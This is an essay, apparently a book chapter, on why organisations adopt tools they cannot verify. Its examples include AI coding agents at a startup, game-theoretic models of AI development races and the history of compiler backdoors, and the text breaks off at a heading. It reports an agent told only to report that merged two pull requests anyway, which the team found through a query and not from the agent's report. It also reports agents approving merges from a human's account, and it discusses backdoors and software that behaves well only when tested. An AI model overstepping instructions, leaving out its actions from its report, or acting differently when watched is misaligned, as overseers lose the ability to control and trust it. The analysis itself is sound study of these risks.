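# Why organisations adopt powerful tools they cannot verify

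## What it means to verify a tool, and why some tools cannot be verified

Organisations depend on many tools they have never checked. A bank runs encryption code it did not write, a hospital keeps its records on another company's servers, and by 2026 many software firms had handed much of their programming to artificial intelligence. Users could check some of these tools but don't, and checking others would cost more than they are willing to pay. One explanation for why organisations adopt them anyway is that a firm that stops to check falls behind competitors that don't, so each adopts early, even if all of them would be better off had everyone checked first.

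Bashi AI, a London startup with three engineers, is a small example. It makes a platform that reads confidential financial documents for credit funds. It built most of that platform in the summer and autumn of 2026 with coding agents, AI systems that read, write and run code over many steps with little human direction.

A coding agent runs on a language model, a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict what comes next and has then been trained to follow instructions. The model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers rather than on rules that someone wrote line by line. The agent runs the model in a loop in which it reads files, proposes a change, runs the program, reads the error messages and tries again. *Harness engineering* (Lopopolo, 2026) describes agents at OpenAI that reproduce a reported bug, write a fix and then operate the application to check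 that the fix works. A single run can last more than six hours, often while the engineers are asleep.

The finished work arrives as a pull request, a proposed change to a codebase that its author submits for approval before it is merged, or added to the shared code. In code review, someone other than the author reads the changed lines, comments on them, and accepts the change or sends it back. Reviewers look for defects, but *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Newman, Bird and colleagues, 2026) also lists spreading knowledge around a team and sharing ownership of the code among the aims of review.

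*Who Approved This?* (Manji, 2026) reviews twelve weeks of this work at Bashi AI, where Manji is technical lead. Manji counted 786 merged pull requests and tied 657 of them to agents. From 3 October, the company's settings required every merge into the main codebase to be approved from an account other than the author's. All 263 merges in the following two weeks, excluding routine bot updates, met this rule, but for 71 of them (27%) the only approval came from an agent using Manji's account. Some of those approvals passed on Manji's decision and others rested on the agent's judgement, but nobody recorded which. The two engineers approved the rest, and at least one of them had agents read the changes first. That engineer reported reading "a good part of the diff, but not every line" (the diff is the list of changed lines). No one can show that any person read all the code merged into the product,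 which handles confidential documents.

Other teams have made this a policy. Lopopolo's team at OpenAI merged about 1,500 pull requests, roughly a million lines, under the rule that "Humans may review pull requests, but aren't required to". Willison's *How StrongDM's AI team build serious software* (2026) reports that StrongDM, a company that sells access-management software, went further and forbade human review. Its engineers instead run the software through scenarios hidden from the coding agents. Stanford Law School's *Built by Agents, Tested by Agents, Trusted by Whom?* finds it striking that a team building security infrastructure treats human review as an obstacle.

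Code went unread before agents began writing it, though. In *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026) found no review on 61% of 33,596 agent-written pull requests on GitHub, which hosts much of the world's public code. But in projects that received pull requests from both agents and people, 29% of the agents' pull requests went without review, compared with 35% of those written by people.

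### Verification, testing and trust

Verifying a tool means gathering evidence strong enough to show that it does what it should and nothing harmful. The second part is usually harder. An engineer can confirm that a payment form takes payments by making a payment. To confirm that the form does not also send card numbers to a stranger, the engineer has to account for everything else the code might do.

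Users can gather evidence that a tool works as it should by testing it, which means running it on chosen inputs and comparing the outputs with the correct ones. They can also read the code or use mathematical proof. Trust means that people rely on a tool, whereas trustworthiness means that the tool deserves it, so people can trust a tool that isn't trustworthy or distrust one that is. An unverifiable tool, meaning one that its user cannot verify, may be trustworthy, but the user has no good way of knowing.

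The kind of failure the user fears also matters. On 1 October a script at Bashi AI read the wrong status field, treated the tests as passed, and merged four pull requests that had not passed them. That was a mistake, and the team fixed it by changing which field the script read. An incident in August is harder to classify. An agent instructed to report and take no action merged two pull requests anyway, and the team learned of it from a routine query, not from the agent's report. The log would look the same whether the agent lost track of the instruction, which would be another mistake, or set it aside to get something done, which would mean it acted against the person it was working for.

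A tool makes ordinary mistakes whenever it meets an input it handles badly, whether or not anyone is checking. But a tool that acts against its user, because of its supplier, an intruder or its own training, may misbehave only when nobody is checking. The clearest example is a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that someone who knows the trigger can set off. Evidence that gives enough assurance about ordinary mistakes can be worthless for detecting a backdoor.

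### Why a user may be unable to verify

Some verification is impossible in principle. Henry Gordon Rice proved in his 1951 doctoral dissertation that, for any non-trivial property of what programs do, no procedure can decide for every program whether it has that property. A property is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it, so "never deletes the customer's files" counts.

No checker can report correctly, for every program, whether it ever deletes the files. To see why, suppose one could. Take any program P and write a new one that runs P in a sealed-off space, where P cannot touch the files, and then deletes the files once P has finished. The new program deletes the files exactly when P finishes, so the checker could be used to determine, for every P, whether it ever finishes. Alan Turing showed in 1936 that no procedure can do that.

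The theorem rules out a single checker that is right about every program. It does not rule out proving particular programs correct, though people sometimes read it that way. Engineers have produced many such proofs by formal verification, in which a computer checks a mathematical proof that a program meets a written specification. The theorem also allows for a checker that errs only on the safe side, rejecting some harmless programs so as never to pass a harmful one.

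A few individual programs cannot be verified. One example is a program that checks every possible proof in some fixed system of mathematics and wipes the disk if it finds a proof that 0 = 1. If the system is consistent, the program is harmless, but by Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem nobody can prove that from within the system. Commercial software is seldom like this. The more pressing problem for a coding agent is that nobody knows how to define "useful code and nothing harmful" precisely enough for a proof.

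Some tools could be checked, but the supplier withholds access to them. Regulators tested cars by measuring what came out of the tailpipe, without examining the software that ran the engine. Volkswagen installed software in its diesel cars that detected an emissions test and turned the emissions controls fully on only during the test. In normal driving, the cars emitted nitrogen oxides at up to 40 times the legal standard, according to *Learn About Volkswagen Violations* by the US Environmental Protection Agency, which served notice on the company in September 2015. In *How They Did It*, Contag, Li and colleagues blame the testing, which was both black-box and standardised and so let an engine's software detect when a test was under way. They also found a second family of test-detecting software in cars from Fiat Chrysler.

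**Cost.** Users often have full access and could check, but checking costs more than they will pay. Code review is now the obvious example. Newman and colleagues say that AI-assisted writing raises the number of pull requests beyond what human reviewers can handle. In *Redesigning source control at Anthropic*, Willison (2026) quotes company figures showing that Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and over 30,000 a day by September. If a person spent fifteen minutes on each, 30,000 changes would take 7,500 hours, or a full working day for more than 900 people. That is possible, but it would use up much of what the agents save.

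Unlike the other two obstacles, cost can change even when the tool does not. An unverifiable tool can become verifiable if someone finds a cheaper way to check it, or if a richer and more frightened buyer is willing to pay for the checking.

### What a clean test record is worth

Suppose a team runs a tool 3,000 times and sees no failures. How often might it still fail?

Let p be the true chance of failure on any one run. If the runs are independent, the chance of no failures in n runs is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which so clean a record would turn up only one time in twenty:

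(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ −ln(0.05)/n ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, the upper bound on the tool's failure rate is about 3/3,000, or 0.1%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no failures in 3,000 trials would be less than one in twenty. This is reassuring for many purposes, but at 30,000 uses a day, a 0.1% failure rate would still mean about 30 failures a day.

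Showing a lower failure rate takes proportionally more testing. According to Ladkin (2015), in *Some Practical Issues in Statistically Evaluating Critical Software*, showing a failure rate below one in 10^x takes 3 × 10^x runs without a failure at 95% confidence, and 4.6 × 10^x at 99%. For the most dangerous uses, the testing takes impractically long. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a system that must have at most a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour mission. Testers running one copy of a system that just met this requirement would wait about ten billion hours, or over a million years, to see one failure. If they ran ten thousand copies at once, they would still wait 114 years.

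The bound also rests on conditions that real testing often breaks. Ladkin names three.

- **The trials must be independent.** If 3,000 tests are really 100 situations tried thirty times each, and each situation always gives the same result, the honest bound is nearer 3% than 0.1%. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, warn that assuming independence can make an assessment "extremely optimistic".
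- **The testers must notice every failure.** Drug trials use the same 3/n rule, and *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to method in medicine, accordingly asks of any trial that reports no harm how thorough its methods of detection were.
- **Future inputs must follow the same distribution as the test inputs.** Ladkin tells of a developer who assured assessors that a piece of software did not depend on GPS signals at all. The assessors switched on a GPS jammer, and the software soon stopped working as intended.

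The problem is much worse when someone intends harm, which nobody in the GPS story did. Suppose an adversary has built in a backdoor that opens only on one string of twenty letters and digits. There are about 10^31 such strings, so 3,000 random ones have practically no chance of including it. The tool passes every test, and the 0.1% bound is true for inputs like those in the tests.

Let t be the share of real uses in which the trigger appears. The failure rate in use is roughly p(1 − t) + t. Testing puts a bound on p but not on t, because whoever holds the trigger chooses when to use it. For a victim who receives the trigger, the chance of failure is 1. Going from 3,000 trials to three million would make the bound on p a thousand times tighter but still put no bound on t. In Volkswagen's cars, the trigger was the absence of a test rather than a secret string, so t was zero in the laboratory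 and close to 1 on the road.

Someone who reads the code may find a trigger that tests miss. But reading a product's source code won't reveal a trigger that an adversary has hidden in the compiler, the program that translates the code into machine instructions, or in the learned numbers of an AI model.

### The argument that adoption outruns verification

None of this yet explains why organisations adopt what they cannot check. They could refuse, or wait. The argument that competition pushes them into it has four premises:

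1. Rivals gain from the tool, so waiting is costly.
2. Buyers cannot tell a trustworthy tool from an untrustworthy one at a price worth paying. In the extreme case the tool is what economists call a credence good, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after using it.
3. Much of the loss from a failure comes late or falls on others. The borne share, meaning the fraction of the loss that falls on the organisation that adopted the tool, is small.
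4. Reputation and certificates satisfy those who ask for assurance without supplying it.

Therefore adoption outruns verification.

The claim that the outcome is bad for everyone taken together depends on the third premise. If adopters bore the whole loss themselves, and soon, adopting early would be an ordinary gamble with their own money, and they would buy checks whenever these were worth buying. The fourth premise has to explain why customers and regulators don't step in. Bashi AI was preparing for a SOC 2 audit, in which an outside firm examines a supplier's controls so that customers can rely on the firm's report. Of the 71 merges approved only by an agent, 43 had reached the live product by mid-October, and Manji expects an auditor would read those approvals as the technical lead's own.

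Lopopolo makes a respectable case that when agents produce work far faster than people can attend to it, "corrections are cheap, and waiting is expensive". If that is right, adopting a tool first and checking it later is often sensible. But Lopopolo was writing about a test version of a product, with hundreds of internal users and some outside testers, where a bug could be annoying but fixed by the afternoon. Correcting a backdoor in a bank's encryption is expensive, and someone other than the bank may have to pay for it.

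## Why competition rewards adopting before checking

Suppose two firms sell the same service, and a new tool would let either produce it faster. Each can adopt the tool now or check it first. If both check, each earns 10 million. If one adopts now while the other checks, the early adopter wins customers and earns 18 million, and its rival earns 2 million. If both adopt now, neither gets ahead, and the expense of hurrying leaves each with 8 million.

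Adopting now also carries a 10% chance that the tool fails and does 100 of damage. The firm bears a share s of that damage, its borne share, and customers or bystanders bear the rest. Its expected loss is 0.1 × 100 × s, or 10s, which gives the firm these expected payoffs:

| | Rival checks first | Rival adopts now |
|---|---|---|
| **Firm checks first** | 10 | 2 |
| **Firm adopts now** | 18 − 10s | 8 − 10s |

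If s is 0.3, a firm whose rival checks gets 15 by adopting now and 10 by checking. If the rival adopts now, the firm gets 5 by adopting now and 2 by checking. Adopting now is therefore dominant, meaning it gives the firm more whatever the rival does. Both firms adopt and get 5 each, when they could have had 10 each by both checking. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. Two careful firms that know the odds exactly can still end up in it. Each adopter also leaves outsiders with an expected loss of 7, so the total for everyone falls from 20 if both firms check to −4 if both adopt.

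If the borne share, s, is large enough, both firms check. Against a rival that checks, adopting now is better only if 18 − 10s is more than 10, which means s is below 0.8. Against a rival that adopts, it is better only if 8 − 10s is more than 2, which means s is below 0.6. So above 0.8 checking is dominant, and the firms check without any agreement or goodwill. Between 0.6 and 0.8, each firm's best move is the opposite of its rival's. At 0.7, for instance, a firm whose rival checks gets 11 by adopting and 10 by checking, but a firm whose rival adopts gets 1 by adopting and 2 by checking. One firm therefore adopts and the other checks, though each would prefer to be the one that adopts.

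A firm may bear only a small share of the damage even if the law makes it liable for all of it. A firm with assets of 30 cannot pay for 100 of damage, so its s is at most 0.3. In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) raise the same worry about AI companies, which may give too little weight to catastrophes that cost more than they could pay. Delay has a similar effect. If a firm will pay 70% of the damage in five years and discounts future money at 10% a year, that payment is equivalent to about 43% of the damage today. This moves the firm from the range where one firm holds back to the range where both rush.

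Drug companies also gain from getting to market early, but they don't generally race to the bottom on safety. Askell and colleagues say the most plausible explanation is that regulation, liability and market pressure make companies in older industries bear more of the cost of their failures.

### When firms can hold back together

If s is again 0.3 but the lone adopter's prize falls from 18 to 12, adopting against a rival that checks yields 12 − 3 = 9, which is less than the 10 from checking. If the rival adopts, adopting still yields 5 and checking yields 2. Each firm therefore does best by doing what the other does. The game has two stable outcomes, one where both check and one where both adopt, and both firms prefer the first. This is an assurance game, in which a firm will check if it is confident enough that its rival will too.

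However, a firm needs to be confident that its rival will check before checking is the better choice. If p is the probability it assigns to the rival checking, its expected payoff is 10p + 2(1 − p) from checking and 9p + 5(1 − p) from adopting, so checking is better only if p is above 3/4. Two firms that would both prefer to check will both adopt if each is only 70% sure that the other will check.

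Askell and colleagues state this condition generally. Let a be a firm's payoff when both cooperate, b when it alone cooperates, c when it alone defects and d when both defect. It should cooperate if

pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d.

Cooperation therefore gets easier with more trust (p) and with higher payoffs for joint restraint (a) and for being the only one to hold back (b). It also gets easier as the payoffs for cheating (c) and for mutual defection (d) fall. But trust does not help in every game. With s = 0.3 and a prize of 18, defecting is the better choice at any level of p. With s = 0.7, more trust makes cooperation harder, because a firm that thinks its rival will probably check has more reason to rush.

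Firms that deal with each other repeatedly are more likely to cooperate, because each can punish cheating later. Askell and colleagues compare the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which inspects US reactors on the industry's behalf, with Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's self-regulation scheme. The nuclear scheme has a better reputation, and they suggest this may be because it has an agreement with a government regulator that can impose real sanctions.

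### Races in which the firms choose the risk

The two-firm game fixes the chance of failure at 10%. In practice, firms also decide how many precautions to take, and a rival's progress may affect that decision. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, model this decision for n teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum µ, and chooses a safety level q from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus q. The team with the highest score wins.

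The winner's AI works with probability q and causes a disaster with probability 1 − q. A team gets 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if a rival's AI works, and 0 after a disaster, where e measures enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Skill mostly decides the race when µ is large, but taking fewer precautions can decide it when µ is small.

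Start with the case where no team knows anyone's capability, not even its own. All the teams are then in the same position and choose the same q. If one of them lowers its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ. Winning is worth q to it and a rival's win is worth q(1 − e), so the gain from winning instead of the rival is eq. Against this, it adds ε to the chance of disaster in the 1/n of cases where it would have won anyway. The teams stop cutting when the two sides balance:

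eq/µ = 1/n, which gives q = µ/(en), up to a maximum of 1.

More teams or more enmity means less safety, and a race that depends more on skill is safer.

Now suppose every team can see the others' capabilities, and the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. To draw level, the second team would have to set its safety Δ below the leader's level, q. Its payoff would be q − Δ if it won that way and q(1 − e) if it let the leader win, so it undercuts the leader whenever q is above Δ/e. The leader therefore can't set its safety above Δ/e without being undercut. This limit lets a leader be careful when it is far ahead, but falls almost to zero in a close race.

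If each team knows only its own capability, the weak ones cut the most corners. The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these chances of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | µ | No team knows any capability | Each knows its own | Each knows all |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 2 | 60% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 1 | 0% | 56% | 42% |

Each of these cases is safest when teams don't know any team's capabilities, including their own, because a team that can't tell whether it is behind has no particular reason to gamble. When enmity is lower, as in the last row, it can still be safer for teams to know everyone's capabilities than to know only their own.

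This result depends on the strong assumptions that the highest score always wins and that each team chooses only once. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) drops the first assumption by letting luck affect who wins. Public knowledge of the teams' positions then makes them more careful when they are far apart, but leads them to cut safety drastically when they are close. Overall, public knowledge is safer than private knowledge, except where a small lead almost guarantees a win.

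Dropping the second assumption matters more. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) studies two firms that keep advancing a technology until they decide to stop. A disaster would end the profits of both. While the risk is low compared with the profit from advancing, each firm carries on whatever its rival does. Once the risk is high enough, each wants to stop if and only if the other stops, which is the mutual-assurance game again. If each firm sees immediately when the other has stopped, they do stop. If they find out too slowly, they may race on until disaster is certain. But when trust is middling, finding out faster can tempt each firm to wait for the other to stop first.

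*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models firms that can also slow down and speed up again as safety research advances. Racing is the only equilibrium when risk is low, and pacing, in which a leader pauses to let safety catch up, is the only one when risk is high. At intermediate risk, either can persist. Pacing is harder to sustain if firms can hide what they have built, because a firm that cheats can build a bigger lead before its rival responds. This runs against the 2013 result because teams in the older model use information to judge how close the race is, while firms in the newer one can also use it to see whether a rival is holding back, in time to respond.

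*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) separates the two pressures in the two-firm game, which are the prize for getting ahead and the small share of the harm that each firm bears. In an illustrative scenario with a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, three labs race through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months. A common rule would extend this to 69 months. The prize accounts for about 65% of the extra risk from racing, or 44% if the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 25%. A lab that slows down alone achieves much less than a common rule would, because its rivals slow only part of the way. *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) finds that above a certain market size, firms race even though success has negative expected value for them.

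These models describe developers, who may be competing for a very large prize. A firm that buys a tool usually has less to gain from being first, because its rivals can subscribe to the same tool next month. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that deploying unverified AI becomes "privately rational" for ordinary firms as AI agents outrun human oversight. But if leads are short, the early adopter's prize may be closer to 12 than to 18, and firms would then adopt mainly because they expect the others to.

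### Copying other firms

Firms can also follow each other when no prize is at stake, because they treat other firms' choices as evidence. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch explained the logic of this herding in 1992.

Suppose firms decide one after another whether to adopt a tool that is in fact bad. Each firm runs its own trial, which gives the right answer 60% of the time, and can see what earlier firms chose but not what their trials showed. If the first two firms adopt, the third infers that both had favourable trials. Even if its own trial was unfavourable, the two favourable ones outweigh it, so it adopts. Because the third firm would have adopted whatever its own trial showed, the fourth learns nothing from that choice. The fourth firm is therefore in the same position as the third and adopts too, as does every firm after it.

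The chance that the first two trials both mislead is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%. The chance that both are correct is 36%. If one firm adopts the tool and the other rejects it, their choices cancel out and the next pair starts afresh. The herd therefore adopts the bad tool with probability 16/(16 + 36), or about 31%. A thousand firms that pooled their trials would almost certainly have rejected it, but without pooling, the thousandth adopter may be following 999 others whose choices rest on two trials.

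Visible failures can stop firms from copying each other's decision to adopt a tool. But if the tool is a credence good, meaning that buyers can't judge its quality even after using it, late adopters have little more evidence to go on than early ones did.

The sociologists Paul DiMaggio and Walter Powell described a less calculating kind of imitation in a 1983 article on why organisations in the same field come to resemble one another. One of their explanations was that an organisation that doesn't understand a technology well, or isn't sure what it wants, models itself on others that it thinks are more successful or more legitimate. Managers have a selfish reason to follow the others, because if the tool fails, a manager who bought what everybody else bought is easier to forgive.

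Choi, Jeon and Menicucci (2026) model two AI developers in *AI Safety and Competition*. Under some conditions, premature deployment is only one of several stable outcomes, and each firm deploys early because it expects the other to. The paper calls this a race to the bottom driven by "fear of missing out".

It is hard to tell copying apart from other motives. IBM's *CEOs are Reshaping C-suite Roles for the AI Era* (2026) reports that 76% of the organisations surveyed had a chief AI officer, up from 26% a year earlier. The role could have spread this fast because organisations copied each other, or because they all suddenly needed someone to take charge of AI.

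### Whether fear of falling behind moves decisions

In IBM (2024), 51% of chief executives agreed that the risk of falling behind was driving them to invest in some technologies before they clearly understood the value, and 64% agreed when IBM (2025) asked a nearly identical question a year later. Yet only 37% of the 2025 group thought it better to be "fast and wrong" than "right and slow", so many were investing in a way they did not recommend. Half said that rapid investment had left their organisation with disconnected technology, according to *CEOs setzen auf KI und bewältigen gleichzeitig die Herausforderungen für Unternehmen* (IBM, 2025), the German release on the same survey of 2,000 executives. In the UK and Ireland, 64% said that the potential gains were so great that they had to accept significant risk to stay competitive (IBM, 2025).

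Technology chiefs, who have to run the systems, describe the same pressure. In a survey by IBM (2026), 80% of them had orders from their chief executive to transform the business with AI. Adoption was outpacing governance in 77% of organisations, and 70% of the executives said that teams were deploying technology faster than the IT department could track. Only 11% felt fully ready for the AI agents they expected within a year. CIO Dive, reporting on the same survey, adds that two-thirds of chief information and technology officers were accountable for AI systems they did not fully control.

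IBM sells AI systems and advice on using them, so it benefits when firms feel an urgent need to adopt AI. The question about falling behind is also about a technology's value, and a firm can be unclear about what a tool is worth even if it has checked that the tool is safe. The surveys are decent evidence that executives feel they are in a race, but weaker evidence that this feeling makes firms skip checks.

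An experiment comes closer to showing behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had 338 participants play a race in pairs. In each round, a player chose either safe development, which moved them one step forward, or unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and paid more immediately. Each unsafe choice increased the player's own risk of a setback after winning or tying the race, to a maximum of 10%, 60% or 90%. The game lasted at least five rounds, then had a 20% chance of ending after each further round.

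Before collecting data, the researchers predicted that players would choose the safe option more often when the maximum risk was higher, and that players' general attitude to risk would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction. Players chose the unsafe option just as often when the maximum risk was 60% as when it was 90%, even though they alone would have suffered the setback.

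The opponent's last move did predict unsafe choices. In the fullest models, an opponent's unsafe move multiplied the odds of an unsafe reply by about 1.8 to 1.9. The researchers looked for this pattern only after their predictions had failed, so the finding needs to be replicated. The evidence on falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. Players who were ahead were significantly less likely to choose the unsafe option in one version of the full model but not in the other. Theory does not always predict that laggards take risks, either. In *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a model of rival states, a laggard facing a moderately hostile competitor does not use a risky technology unless it catches up.

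Some companies have required their staff to use AI or to produce more work. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) reports that Shopify, which runs software for online shops, made effective use of AI "a fundamental expectation" of every employee. Coinbase, a cryptocurrency exchange, dismissed engineers who did not adopt the tools. Another software firm ordered its engineers to double their merged pull requests, and they reached that target after ten months.

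An order of this kind creates a small version of the two-firm game inside the company. An engineer who refuses the tool may lose the job. If the tool is unsound, most of the damage falls on the company and its customers, perhaps years later, after the engineer has moved on. So the employee can bear a much smaller share of the damage than the employer. The orders don't include instructions to skip checks, but a manager can count who uses a tool far more easily than who checks its work. The orders also don't prove that fear of competitors was the motive.

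### The case for adopting first

Competition does not always push firms to hurry. Askell and colleagues acknowledge research arguing that the advantages of moving late often outweigh those of moving first. Latecomers can copy what the pioneer paid to develop, and they know more about the market and what regulators will demand.

This kind of learning changes the two-firm game. With s = 0.3 and the original prize of 18, suppose a firm that waits while its rival rushes learns enough from the rival's mistakes to earn 6 instead of 2. Rushing alongside the rival still earns 5, so waiting is now the better response to a rival that rushes. One firm therefore rushes while the other waits, where before both rushed.

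Firms can even be too cautious. In the model by Choi and colleagues, a firm can test its AI privately or deploy it and find out whether it is safe. If private tests reveal little and the two firms' systems are similar, each firm has a reason to let the other deploy first. Sometimes neither deploys, although their combined profits would be higher if both did.

Adopting AI quickly has also brought smaller gains than the talk suggests. Chief executives in IBM's 2025 survey said that only 25% of their AI initiatives had delivered the expected return and that 16% had spread across the whole enterprise. He et al. describe the evidence on AI coding tools as "far more modest" than industry leaders' promises. Controlled experiments found that developers were 21–56% faster on isolated tasks, a public-sector study found no significant change, and experienced open-source developers were 19% slower with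 the tools of early 2025. A firm that did not adopt AI that year probably lost little. But the tools have improved a great deal since, and firms act on the gains they expect, so they rush to adopt even if the rush later proves wasteful.

Many mistakes also do little damage. If a failure in the two-firm game did 5 in damage instead of 100, the expected loss would drop to 0.5. If one firm then adopted early and the other checked, the total for everyone would be 18 + 2 − 0.5 = 19.5, almost the same as the 20 from both checking. That total leaves out what the second firm learns from the first, which could easily be worth more than the 0.5 difference. Choi and colleagues cite work by Joshua Gans showing that whether delay is best depends on how people learn about a technology's harms and whether those harms can be reversed. They also cite Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman, who find that society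 does best to adopt a risky technology gradually while learning about it.

Perhaps the strongest argument for adopting a tool first is that using it is a kind of verification. The 3/n rule, which requires the same conditions here as in testing, would lower the upper bound on a tool's failure rate to 0.01% after a single day of 30,000 uses without a failure. Those uses would also be requests from real users, which no laboratory can fully imitate. A firm that studies a tool for a year before letting anyone use it may know less about it than a firm that gives it to twenty people for a month, watches closely and keeps the old system running.

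A month without incidents is no better evidence against a backdoor than a clean test record. Firms can learn from others' failures only if those failures become public and some firms have waited to adopt. If a whole industry adopts similar tools in the same year, no firm is still waiting to learn from the others, and a shared fault can hit all of them at once.

Adoption also becomes harder to reverse over time. AI agents learn a user's preferences and become part of daily work, and Choi and colleagues note that leaving then means losing that personalisation, retraining systems and disrupting other software that depends on the agents. The twenty people in the trial can go back to the old system at the end of the month, but five years later that system may be gone, along with the staff who knew how to run it.

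## Compilers: trusting the program that builds every other program

Nearly every organisation depends on compilers, directly or through its suppliers. Hardly anyone reads the machine instructions that a compiler produces from source code. Programmers used to write those instructions themselves, but most stopped within a few years in the late 1950s, mainly for financial reasons.

### How FORTRAN won programmers over

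Before 1954, almost all programmers wrote in machine language or assembly language, which spell out a computer's operations one at a time. John Backus led a team at IBM that designed FORTRAN, a language in which engineers could write formulas, and built a compiler to translate it for the IBM 704. In *The History of FORTRAN I, II, and III*, Backus (1981) recalls that programmers were convinced no machine could write efficient programs. Their evidence was earlier "automatic programming" systems, which had made computers run five or ten times slower. Enthusiasts had credited some of these systems with almost human understanding, though they were clumsy and hard to use.

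These doubts were about speed, not about whether a compiler might do something harmful. Backus's team believed that customers might reject FORTRAN if its programs ran only half as fast as hand-written ones, so it treated the language as the easy part and concentrated on making the compiler's output efficient. The compiler rearranged programs so thoroughly that its output baffled even the people who had built it. In a 1978 talk, printed as *Transcript of Presentation*, Backus said that they would mistake some of the output for an error, study it carefully "and finally realize it was correct".

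IBM sent the FORTRAN compiler to customers in April 1957. A year later, a survey of 26 sites found that over half used FORTRAN for most of their problems. By the autumn of 1958, it was producing more than half the machine instructions for some 66 computers. Asked what explained this, Backus answered that "mainly it was economics", according to *Transcript of Question and Answer Section*. A computer centre usually spent at least as much on programmers as on the computer, and debugging took a quarter to a half of the computer's time. If the two costs were equal and debugging took half the computer's time, three-quarters of the budget went on writing and fixing programs.

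Customers could easily check IBM's claim about speed by timing a FORTRAN program against a hand-written one, and they could compare the answers. Reading the machine instructions was much more work. IBM gave each site a complete listing of the compiler, four or five inches thick. But FORTRAN was meant to let engineers and scientists write their own programs, and many of them had no other reason to learn the machine's instructions.

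Some customers did not check what they were installing. In April 1957, Westinghouse's Bettis laboratory, which designed naval reactors, received an unlabelled box of about 2,000 punched cards with no instructions. The staff guessed that it was the FORTRAN compiler, fed it into their computer and used it to compile a test program. The program printed 28 pages of results, which were correct apart from a few formatting errors.

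Customers kept finding bugs until late that summer, and IBM sent corrections to every site. Customers had adopted the compiler first and checked it later, which went well because the faults were honest mistakes, many of them showed up in use, and the same correction worked for everybody.

### A backdoor that survives recompiling

A compiler can also hide deliberate harm. *Multics Security Evaluation* (1974), by US Air Force officers Paul Karger and Roger Schell, reviewed the security of Multics, a multi-user operating system. They considered an attacker who adds a backdoor to a compiled program, or binary. The backdoor leaves no trace in the program's source code, but recompiling the program removes it.

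An attacker could get round this by tampering with the compiler instead. Most of the privileged core of Multics was written in the programming language PL/I. A tampered PL/I compiler could add a backdoor whenever it compiled part of that core. Since the compiler was itself written in PL/I, it could also add the tampering to each new version of itself. Karger and Schell estimated that this would cost perhaps five times as much as their simpler attacks, which had cost under $4,000. They noted that a foreign agent would readily pay several hundred times as much.

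Karger and Schell also tested whether a backdoor would spread through normal software distribution. *Thirty Years Later* (2002) reports that they planted a simpler, harmless one in Multics at MIT, and that the manufacturer, Honeywell, then delivered it to the Pentagon. The 1974 report hinted at the backdoor, but nobody found it until about a year after publication.

Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, built the compiler version. He described it in October 1983, when he accepted the Turing Award, computing's highest honour (*Running the "Reflections on Trusting Trust" Compiler*, 2023). The printed lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust* (Thompson, 1984), credits the idea to an "Unknown Air Force Document". Karger and Schell later gave Thompson a copy of the document.

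Thompson starts with a program that prints an exact copy of its own source. This sounds impossible, because the program would have to contain itself, but an English sentence can do much the same thing:

> Write out the following text, then write it again in quotation marks: "Write out the following text, then write it again in quotation marks:"

Anyone who follows this instruction produces the same line, because the words appear twice, once as an instruction and once as the text to copy. Extra words added in both places would also appear in every copy. A self-reproducing program can likewise carry any amount of what Thompson calls "excess baggage", a property he needs later.

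Next he shows how a compiler can pass on a rule that no longer appears in its source. In the language C, programmers write `\n` for the character that starts a new line. The C compiler is written in C, and its source defines `\n` as `\n`. This works because the existing compiler binary contains the right number for that character.

Suppose someone now wants to add `\v` for the vertical tab, which is character number 11. The old compiler doesn't accept `\v`, so the programmer first writes the number 11 in the compiler's source, compiles it and installs the result. The new compiler accepts `\v`, so the programmer can replace the 11 in the source with `\v` and compile again. The number 11 is no longer in the source, but every later version of the compiler will still produce it.

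The attack combines these two tricks. Thompson changed the C compiler so that, when it compiled the Unix login program, it added code to accept either the user's password or one that he knew. Anyone reading the compiler's source would have spotted this, so he added a second change that inserted both changes into the new binary whenever the compiler compiled itself. The second change had to include a copy of itself, so he wrote it as a self-reproducing program. He compiled the altered source once, installed the binary and deleted the alterations from the source. After that, anyone who used that binary to recompile the clean source got a compiler that still contained both changes.

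### What the argument proves

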